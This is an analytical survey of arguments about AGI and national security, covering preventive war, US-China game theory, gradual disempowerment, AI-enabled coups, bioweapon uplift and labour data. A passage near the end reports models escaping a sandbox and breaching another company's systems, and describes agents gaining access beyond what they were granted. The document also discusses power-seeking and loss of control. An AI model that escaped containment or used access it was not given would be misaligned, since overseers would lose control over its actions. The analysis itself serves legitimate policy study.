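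The third row shows what a believable promise would be worth. If the state could rely on its rival to share the benefits of peace fairly after the shift, it would tolerate a much higher risk. The last row is the usual case for nuclear deterrence, in which war costs so much that no fear of the future justifies it. (Whether AGI could let one side escape those costs by disarming the other is a separate question.)

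The example favours attacking in one way, because it assumes that a war settles the rivalry permanently. An attack that only delayed the rival's project by a couple of years would be worth less.

### Fear without AGI

The *q* in this calculation is a belief. If a government puts it at 40% and the true figure is zero, the government will still attack, so an "AGI war" could start over a project that was never going to work. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because they believed it had or was developing weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

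Mueller's argument centres on how rival states react. Writing in 2025, he used a demanding definition of AGI that includes the ability to improve itself, and did not expect it before the 2030s. He also assumed that armies and economies would take more than a few years to absorb it. But he thinks that leaders' beliefs about the pace of progress matter more for deterrence than the actual pace. A government that thought its rival would soon be capable of a disarming first strike with AGI might act to prevent it, even if such a strike were technically impossible.

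Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, also places the main danger before AGI arrives. She worries about a long period in which governments know little about one another's abilities and intentions and have many chances to misjudge them. This is closer to Fearon's other explanation, hidden strength, than to the commitment problem. But the two can combine, because a government that can't see how far its rival has got has to guess at *q* and can't safely accept the rival's word that it is low.

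Talk about AGI can therefore be dangerous too. Mueller advises a country that leads the race not to oversell the military potential of its technology to a nervous rival. He admits that the US government has little control over this, because companies seeking investment have good reasons to promise as much as they can. A rival's defence ministry may also hear what executives tell shareholders.

### When an attack is likeliest

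Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask what the political consequences would be if rapid progress towards AGI continued. RAND later published a version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the paper's four main variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430*: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

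The first three have counterparts in the worked example. The fourth is an assumption of the example, in which a stronger rival always presses its advantage. Canada would have little chance in a war with the United States, but it does not plan to attack first because it does not expect an invasion. A government that expected the same restraint from a rival with AGI would have much less to fear. But Burdette and Demelash count excessive demands as a threat, as well as armed attack, so a leader who expected blackmail rather than invasion might still see conflict as inevitable.

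They find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds rise further if leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, the danger falls, because a country that is behind can hope to catch up. This agrees with the calculation above, in which a gradual decline never led to war.

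Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This goes against the usual picture of a desperate country attacking as it falls behind. The leading country may have better weapons, and it stands to lose its monopoly if others catch up.

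Their paper still describes an extreme case in which leaders might attack. If leaders thought they were about to fall permanently under the power of enemies bent on destroying them, and that force could prevent this without a general war, they "might roll the iron dice", a phrase associated with the German chancellor in 1914. Clark sees a dilemma here for anyone who advises governments. It seems irresponsible not to tell leaders how powerful AI may become, but leaders who are convinced of it are the most likely to attack.

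RAND reaches a similar conclusion in its summary of *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, by Burdette, Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak. The six are preventive war, new opportunities for aggression, cheaper wars, social upheaval that leaders try to deflect abroad, accidents with military AI, and bad advice from machines. The authors think none of them is likely to start a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and other safeguards reduce the risk further. These general reasons to expect restraint are weaker for a leader who thinks AGI is about to remove one of them.

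*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that US policymakers rehearse how they might block a Chinese AGI project and at what point they would act. Stokes treats strikes on Chinese data centres as an extreme option to consider if China makes a surprise breakthrough, and he warns about escalation. Collins (2026) covered the report under the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, which makes the proposal sound firmer than it is. Still, a Chinese official who read either text would have some reason to think that the United States might strike first.

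Data centres have also become military targets. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history, and says that Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of dozens more sites. Iran was retaliating for a US and Israeli campaign against it, not trying to prevent AGI. The strikes show that a government at war will attack data centres, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a government at peace would start a war to do so.

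### When both sides are choosing

In the worked example, one government makes a decision and its rival is assumed to be passive. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) has the United States and China choose at the same time. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In Root's version, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium both countries sabotage each other.

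Root then adds complications. The incentive to compete becomes stronger if a breakthrough might produce a "wonder weapon". The chance of a pre-emptive strike makes things worse, and so does playing the game repeatedly. The effect of repetition is less expected, because it often helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating in later rounds. The result changes only when Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, or AI that pursues unintended goals. These could give both governments a reason to cooperate.

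An earlier RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a compatible conclusion. It predicts that incentives will keep favouring faster development until countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. Common knowledge means that each side knows about the risks, knows that the other side knows, and so on.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) use the same kind of reasoning to argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. Whether a game-theoretic model predicts mutual restraint or mutual sabotage depends on what each government expects to gain by winning and how much it fears a disaster that would hit both. Modellers have to assume these facts about leaders' beliefs. Root's result is best read as a warning about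 what happens if leaders see AGI mainly as a prize.

How rival states react depends partly on whether they think AGI is dangerous in itself. If both governments came to share MIRI's belief that nobody could control a superintelligence, neither would want to win the race, and an agreement would be easier. But the same belief could give a government another reason to attack. A LessWrong post, *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, points out that the first state with a decisive AGI would threaten all the others "through coercion or accidental loss of control". A government that feared its rival's carelessness might strike even if it trusted the rival's intentions. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the two sides are talking. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

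### Could a government see the shift coming, and stop it?

A government can only act on a shift it notices. CNAS suggests that AGI may not arrive as a single event or be visible from outside, and Mueller also expects outsiders to find progress hard to follow. People who can use GPT-6 Astra still disagree about whether it is AGI. An intelligence agency judging a secret model in another country would have less evidence, and its government might well hesitate to start a war based on the agency's assessment.

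There are two replies. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that China could probably keep track of American projects. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* warns that a government that couldn't tell when its rival was about to pull ahead might act early to be safe. Poor information therefore leaves a wide range of reasonable guesses for *q* and does not bring it down to zero. On the first set of invented numbers, any value above 22% would be enough.

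The second reply assumes that leaders are worried. IAPS notes that many influential people in China doubt that superintelligence is near. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley and may never do so. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, then copy the results and try to use them better. In that case, an attack would destroy the research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. All this makes a Chinese attack less likely for now, but opinions can change quickly after a striking demonstration.

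Even a government that was sure of the threat would need to find a target worth attacking. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, the models themselves, and the researchers and investors behind them. The American AI industry is so large and varied that a few precise strikes would not cripple it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that a state could credibly threaten to cripple a rival's AI sector without using nuclear weapons. The attacker would then face the worst combination in the worked example, a war that brings heavy losses and settles little.

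But having many targets also makes defence difficult, because an attacker needs to find only one important weak point. Mueller notes that a cheap attack may be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Instead of using missiles, a government might corrupt a model, sabotage a power line or threaten key researchers, and hope that nobody could prove who was responsible. The threat of retaliation in kind might not deter a country that is losing the race, since it might gladly sacrifice its own weaker AI industry to damage a stronger one.

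Burdette and Demelash therefore suggest dispersing and hardening data centres so that progress does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of winning the race. Such measures would make an open assault less attractive but would do less against quiet sabotage, which is easier to start and deny.

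### Short leads and earlier power shifts

The argument for preventive war also needs AGI to bring a large and lasting advantage. CNAS argues that AGI would not bring dominance automatically. A country would have to turn it into wealth and weapons at a reasonable cost compared with other ways of getting them, and might sometimes fail. Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection thirty years after his article on war, is sceptical for similar reasons. Getting from an idea for a weapon to its use depends on physics, engineering, factories and training. He also expects AGI to give a country little power to coerce a nuclear-armed state, which could respond to threats by raising the risk of nuclear war. If that is right, the fall from 0.5 to 0.2 in the worked example is far too steep for a contest between the United States and China.

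People who expect a lasting lead usually expect it to come from an intelligence explosion. As IAPS describes it, one side automates AI research, uses the better AI to speed up the research again, and turns a small lead into an enormous one. That side could then interfere with its competitors' work before they caught up. Whether progress can accelerate like this is an empirical question, but leaders would have to act before they knew the answer.

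A short lead is not necessarily safe either, because it moves the commitment problem to the other side. Suppose that in the worked example the rival now has AGI and a 0.8 chance of winning a war, but knows that the first state will catch up in the next period and restore even odds. The rival gets (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 7 by attacking at once. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize now and 6 out of 10 later, because the first state won't accept less than the 4 it could get by fighting. That comes to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so attacking is better. This may help to explain why Burdette and Demelash worry more about a country trying to keep its monopoly. The leader has the least reason to attack when it expects to stay ahead or to lose its lead slowly.

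History gives the best reason to doubt that any of this will happen. Great powers have risen and declined many times, mostly without a preventive war. The United States overtook Britain peacefully around the start of the twentieth century. Between 1945 and 1949 it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union before that changed, but the government let the monopoly lapse. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and again decided against it. These cases are hard to explain with a simple version of the theory, because the shifts were large, the leaders could see them coming, and nobody could make a binding promise.

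Some historical cases point the other way. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly to fight Russia before the Russian army grew stronger. Mueller notes that Japan's leaders chose a disastrous war in 1941 because they thought peace would be worse, and suggests that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel the same way. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, each in a single raid on a visible target in a country that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

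The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and their AI industries are spread over many sites, so the American restraint of the 1940s and 1960s is probably a better guide than the Israeli raids to whether one would openly attack the other. It is a poorer guide to covert sabotage, where the attacker may seem to have little to lose and may hope to escape blame. Mueller expects major wars to remain the easiest to deter and limited attacks to be harder. But limited attacks can escalate into major wars, and a government that secretly damaged a rival's AGI project would be relying on the rival never to find out, or not to respond if it did.

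## The view that the danger lies in what AI does to societies

AI could also do lasting damage to a country that faces no foreign threat, even if the machines did exactly what their owners asked. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appearing in about 2027, with 50 million AIs, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Amodei lists five things that should worry a national security adviser. The AIs might have hostile aims of their own. Terrorists might use them to kill people on a huge scale, or a dictator or company might use them to seize power. They might put most people out of work just by competing with them peacefully, and the speed of change might do unforeseen harm.

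A machine with its own aims is one of the five dangers Amodei lists. He puts it first but doesn't strictly rank them, and he worries "likely substantially more" about seizures of power than about attacks by small groups. He considers misalignment a real risk, but thinks people who call it inevitable have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. The other four dangers work through people, and each takes several steps to become a catastrophe.

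### When employers and governments no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to run. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Farmers and baristas supply coffee to earn wages, and their customers can buy it because they earn wages too. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has some reason to educate people and avoid provoking them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do.

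If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, firms that kept their human staff would lose business to firms that didn't, so wages would fall and income would go to whoever owned the AI. Strikes would be less effective because employers could carry on without the strikers. Households would have less to spend, so companies would cater to them less. The government would come to rely on taxes from AI companies and have less reason to pay for schools or listen to protesters. People could lose much of their political influence in this way without losing the right to vote.

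AI could start replacing workers before it can do their jobs as well as they do. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI. Young people may also decide not to train for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire. Wages might be a misleading guide to how much work AI has taken over. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

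Their closest real example is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar income and taxes its citizens lightly. Such a government can ignore most people and use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work and still have much influence in elections. Strong institutions can evidently protect people who produce little, though no country has yet tried this with nearly its whole population.

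### Power without accomplices

Anyone who seizes a country needs other people to cooperate, but soldiers may refuse to shoot and officials may leak the plan. Amodei points out that this dependence limits how repressive today's dictatorships can be. As AI takes over surveillance, policing and fighting, a leader needs fewer helpers, so fewer people can refuse. Eventually a small group that controlled the AI systems could take power against the wishes of nearly everyone else, and keep it by finding opponents before they organise.

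In Kreps and colleagues' collection, James Fearon cites a 2025 paper on "AI-enabled coups" by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They warn that heads of state, military officials or the leaders of an AI project could create an AI workforce loyal to one person, perhaps secretly. An army might install a system that seemed to follow the law, and learn only during the coup whose orders it followed. Making AI more obedient could help the plotters, unless outsiders could check whom it obeys.

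Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, which already runs a high-tech surveillance state, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies themselves. (Anthropic has a commercial interest in the chip export controls that Amodei recommends against China.) Including democracies makes sense because they too rely on soldiers and officials who can refuse an unlawful order. A balance of power between countries would not solve the problem, because each government could still use its AI against its own people.

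Power could also concentrate without a coup. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP, a share Amodei puts at $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. If a few people owned the AI that did most of the work, they could have enormous influence over a government that no longer depended on ordinary workers.

### Destructive skills in small groups

Killing very large numbers of people takes both a motive and unusual skill, and Amodei thinks the two seldom go together. Someone who could create a plague has probably spent years in training and has a career to lose. There are exceptions, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. An AI acting as the "malicious mentor" in Mitre's testimony would give people with the motive the skill they lack.

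Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in 100 million tries to cause a pandemic each year, which makes 80 attempts worldwide, and that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰, or about 8%. If AI triples the chance for each attempt, this rises to about 21%. It rises further if more people try because the methods have become easier.

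The number of attempts is the least certain assumption. Amodei concedes that a germ might infect the attacker, that it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and that making one would take months of patience. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as it became widely possible, but he considers potential attackers' lack of interest "very flimsy protection". Other protections have gaps too. In an MIT study that he cites, 36 of 38 suppliers of made-to-order DNA filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

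Fearon goes further and considers this the main threat AGI poses to national security. He doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence, so he worries less about conquest by a rival state than about terrorists and other small groups with weapons of mass destruction. He is also slightly less concerned about states that develop biological weapons, because they must fear retaliation and the infection of their own people. The difficulty of manufacturing and delivering weapons on an industrial scale has probably held small groups back so far, but this matters much less for a germ that spreads by itself.

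The other half of the threat Fearon describes is mass subversion. Individuals and small groups could use AI to run more effective propaganda campaigns, which would leave people less willing to trust the government or one another. Society would then find it harder to act together, including to deal with the harms of AI. Fearon expects more division and scepticism, of the kind that social media already produce without much help from AI. He considers it fanciful that AGI could make a huge majority believe whatever its master wanted.

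Fearon calls this ranking "my guess". He also says he has no considered view on AI systems with their own agency, so he hasn't compared terrorism with the danger that worries MIRI. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include today's language models, which means the main threat he identifies does not depend on a future breakthrough.

### Handing over decisions

Kulveit and colleagues' larger worry is that people will give up control of their institutions through a long series of sensible choices. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because the AI is faster, and its competitors have to follow. A minister asks an AI which law to pass, then how to write it, and later what it means. The few people who still review these decisions can't keep up, so they use more AI. In the end people still sign the documents but no longer understand the decisions well enough to change them, and going back would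 make them slower than their rivals.

This can happen without any machine seeking power. Each AI system may do what its users ask while the institution as a whole gradually moves away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them or lose out to healthier communities. An ideology that AI systems could spread and sustain by themselves would not be limited in this way.

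A healthy institution can sometimes correct a failing one, as when governments regulate markets, but the failing institution can also influence the one meant to correct it. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. A remedy may also move the problem from one institution to another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could go on buying what they needed, but they would depend on the government for their living while it no longer depended on them for taxes.

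*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, from AI that displaces workers to people who can't afford basic necessities. It would be hard to say when anyone should have raised the alarm. Because no single agent or event causes the disaster, much of the paper's remedy involves managing how AI enters society and meeting people's needs.

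### One blow or many

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence turning on people. An accumulative catastrophe develops through many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until it collapses after a shock it could have survived earlier.

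Her example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals break into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents.

The blackouts cut off essential services and crash financial markets that AI-driven manipulation had already made unstable. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them so divided that officials struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start making serious errors under the unusual conditions. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each failure makes the next one worse, though any of them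 would have been manageable alone.

The story shows how an accumulative catastrophe could happen, but not how likely it is, since Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities and every part of it has to go badly. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as people saw when COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Most economies were growing again within a year or two, however, so for her argument to work, AI would have to damage the ability to recover as well as cause the initial shocks. She thinks it would, since each new disruption would leave society less able to correct itself.

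### How much of this needs AGI

Kasirzadeh says her argument holds for AGI and for narrower systems with extreme abilities. The other mechanisms depend on AGI to different degrees, and most could begin well before it exists.

| Mechanism | What could start it | What the worst outcome would need |
|---|---|---|
| People's labour loses its weight | AI that does some office tasks cheaply | AI and robots that can do nearly all jobs, including new ones |
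| Power concentrates | Surveillance software and drones under central control | Systems that can replace most soldiers, police and officials |
| Destructive skills spread | A specialised model for biology or hacking | The same, with more capable models and access to materials |
| Decisions pass to machines | Software that screens job applicants or recommends investments | AI that runs most institutions, or that people trust to do so |

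The labour argument depends most on generality. Even when a machine does 90% of a job, workers can do ten times as much of the other 10%, so their pay and numbers may not fall. If machines take over the whole job, people can move to different work. Workers lose both options only if machines can do that other work too. By contrast, one person who controlled several specialised systems might be able to stage a coup without AGI.

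### Jobs and cyberattacks up to December 2026

If AI is starting to weaken workers' position, the first signs should appear in office work. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report figures from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

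Few of these missing workers appear in the usual measures of job loss. Unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, out of more than a million US layoffs in an ordinary month. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". RBC's *Frozen job ladder* also finds that fewer young workers may be entering jobs exposed to AI, a trend that standard job-loss statistics miss.

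These figures don't show how much of the gap AI caused. The gap's size depends on assuming that the old growth would have continued, and higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the fall in core white-collar sectors from late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared, so AI can hardly have started it. Amodei, who predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, agreed in his 2026 essay that it was probably not displacing jobs yet. Layoff counts are no more reliable as evidence of cause, because a company with poor sales may prefer to blame AI.

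Comparisons between jobs are more useful. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use a lot of AI, while it hardly changed in the wider economy. This suggests AI plays some part, though such industries may also have overhired more during the pandemic. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people did with Anthropic's AI. After 2023, real wage growth in occupations that used AI heavily fell by 6.7% relative to the others, but the paper found no effect on employment. The lowest earners lost most and top earners lost nothing measurable, which doesn't fit a simple account of AI replacing well-paid professionals.

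In the McKinsey consultancy's report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the US economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only about one in seven workers could move into a growing job with little or no retraining. Gina Raimondo, who co-founded RAISE US, told the Associated Press that AI could cause enough unemployment to "destabilize our country and our democracy" (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). US unemployment is 4.0%, far from that level. It is also an indirect measure of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. They would track labour's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

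The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, because investigators can sometimes see attackers using AI. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*.

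These warnings fit the claim that AI spreads destructive skills, but they don't prove it. The UK agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The rise could come from experienced criminals working faster with AI, rather than from beginners who could not have attacked anyone before. Better detection could also account for some of it. An attempted attack on a power company falls far short of the blackouts in Kasirzadeh's story. Amodei worries less about hacking than about biology because hacking is less likely to kill people and easier to defend against.

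### Would societies recover?

The main objection to this view is that societies have absorbed disruptive technologies before. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and hardly any do now, but most of the people who would have farmed found other work. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) notes that large sectors have often shed jobs while the overall labour market stayed healthy.

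Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar complaint about Kasirzadeh and about Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička thinks the societies they describe slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition because their scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, whereas real people form movements, change their minds and vote for new laws. But Jedlička expects this opposition to bring serious conflict, perhaps before very powerful AI exists. The belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could cause an upheaval whether or not it is true, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

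Amodei replies that AI will move faster and affect more kinds of work. Farming declined over generations, so many farmers' children could start out in factory jobs rather than retrain in middle age. Trainees in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so an AI that can replace one group can probably replace the others, and it will also be good at many newly created jobs. Some companies will take years to adopt it, but Amodei thinks this will only delay the effects. He accepts that speed alone would make the change more painful without making the harm permanent. The breadth of AI's abilities is the better reason to think workers might not recover.

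Kulveit and colleagues' argument about dependence is a stronger reply. Workers in industrial countries won better conditions partly because they could strike, and governments extended rights partly because they needed soldiers and taxpayers. If employers and governments can rely on AI instead, people lose the means by which they recovered from earlier shocks. However, people still have this power and would lose it only as AI replaced them, so they could use it early to obtain, say, a share in the ownership of AI companies or legal limits on automated policing. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would act in time, because every company and country that held back would be at a disadvantage, and AI companies would have ever more money to spend on lobbying. Amodei already sees a public backlash, but thinks much of it is aimed at the wrong problems, such as how much water data centres use.

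A society's ability to recover also depends on the kind of harm. A country with mass unemployment could still vote to share out the wealth. An engineered pandemic might kill millions, but the survivors could rebuild. A government with an automated army and police force would be much harder to remove than any past dictatorship, because it would have no human soldiers or police who could change sides. The argument that AI could do permanent damage is therefore strongest for automated armies and police, and weakest for unemployment.

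## Whether general intelligence marks a threshold of danger

Surveillance software, cheap office automation and misused hacking tools can all do harm without AGI. In a 2025 essay for their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone. They expect no sudden jump in what AI systems can do, or in how they affect the world, when somebody builds it. They think a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act differently.

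### Why AGI might not be a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be hard to recognise and slow to have an effect. The Manhattan Project's success was obvious when an atomic bomb exploded, and it quickly affected the war and world politics. Electricity, computers and the internet, by contrast, took decades to spread because firms had to develop useful products, retrain staff and reorganise their work. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable because it lasted for decades.

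On this view, OpenAI's definition of AGI, which compares machines with people at paid work, describes the state of the world rather than a machine. If society doesn't let AI run large medical experiments on people, AI can't do a medical researcher's whole job, however clever it is. Laboratory tests therefore couldn't show whether a new system met the definition, and people would have to wait until employers had tried it.

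Narayanan and Kapoor also noted in 2025 that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, although the task seems trivial. That gap has since narrowed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Astra booked a tennis court while formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game. A demonstration is still far from a product that a business can leave unattended.

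The essay applies the same reasoning to rival states. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, most of them in private companies, so secrets spread quickly. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the American leaders, and they think a lead of a few months matters little if countries take decades to make good use of the technology. This would remove the sudden shift in power that makes preventive war attractive. But the essay leaves out military AI, and even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an announcement of AGI should change nothing, a frightened government might disagree and attack.

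Narayanan and Kapoor answer people who fear the machine itself by distinguishing capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks it receives, and power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people connect it to. Proving a theorem takes capability, while ordering laboratory materials also takes an account with a supplier. They therefore deny that AI will reach a level of capability at which people can no longer control it. They expect companies to have good business reasons to supervise their systems, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary. They cite self-driving cars as an encouraging precedent, although Uber's engineers turned off an emergency brake for business reasons before the fatal crash in 2018.

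The distinction works well for a system that stays within the limits people set. Carlsmith agrees that if a system doesn't seek power, the power it already has limits the harm it can do. He is concerned about systems that acquire more. An agent with access to one mailbox could find a password there and use it to enter company accounts that nobody had decided to let it use. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whatever the reason for the breach, nobody had granted them that access. A sufficiently capable system can use its capabilities to gain power, so people don't fully control how much power it has.

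Slow diffusion is a strong reason to doubt that there will be sudden mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason to doubt the danger of attacks. It gives office workers time to change jobs. It does little to protect a power company if a single criminal already has a capable hacking agent.

Some critics go further and think the idea of AGI itself does harm. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts the governance of digital technology. His colleague Lindsay, in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero. He is more afraid of what people will do because they believe in it. They might miscalculate in a crisis, end up in long wars that AI fails to win, or invest so much that disappointment causes a financial crash.

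Lindsay defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human abilities in every area, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. His deeper reason for doubt is that computers don't care about anything, so humans will still supply the judgement that guides a war. He may be right about judgement in his sense of the word, but the argument from power-seeking doesn't depend on machines caring about anything.

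### Danger without a threshold

Someone can reject the idea that AGI marks a threshold of danger and still expect a catastrophe. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* points out that an expert who wanted to make a new biological weapon would need only a model with strong biological abilities. Because AI has improved unevenly, the article predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest, which it compares to a toddler with a gun. It still treats AGI as necessary for loss of control.

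Carlsmith doubts even that, because his argument depends on planning and strategic awareness rather than on generality. These properties also come in degrees, so any precise cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.

Andrew Critch and David Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), define the dangerous kind of system by its effects. They call an AI "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop it. Such an AI would not have to be good at everything. It might succeed by copying itself very quickly or by being exceptionally good at influencing people. Critch and Krueger think most changes on this scale would kill us even if the AI were not hostile, because humans can live only within a narrow range of temperatures and air chemistry.

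This definition of prepotence covers what people fear without requiring anyone to decide what intelligence is. But whether people could stop a system depends on the people as well as the machine. A system that would otherwise be easy to switch off might be unstoppable if AI already ran the power stations. People also could not confirm that a system was prepotent by deploying it and watching what happened.

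*Defining dangerous AI* (2025) argues that the usual concept of AGI ignores how other agents affect what an AI can do and what it has reason to do. The paper replaces general intelligence with "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to exert influence across a range of similar environments that contain other agents. A brilliant mathematician with no talent for dealing with people would have little power-intelligence.

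On this account, an AI with high power-intelligence is dangerous only if its relationship with others could give it a reason to harm them. The paper considers competition, dependence and complementarity (where each side contributes something the other lacks). An AI that needs people to run its data centres would lose by killing them, however good it is at getting its way. If robots took over that work, the AI could suddenly become much more dangerous without any improvement in its abilities, so a capability test would not detect the change.

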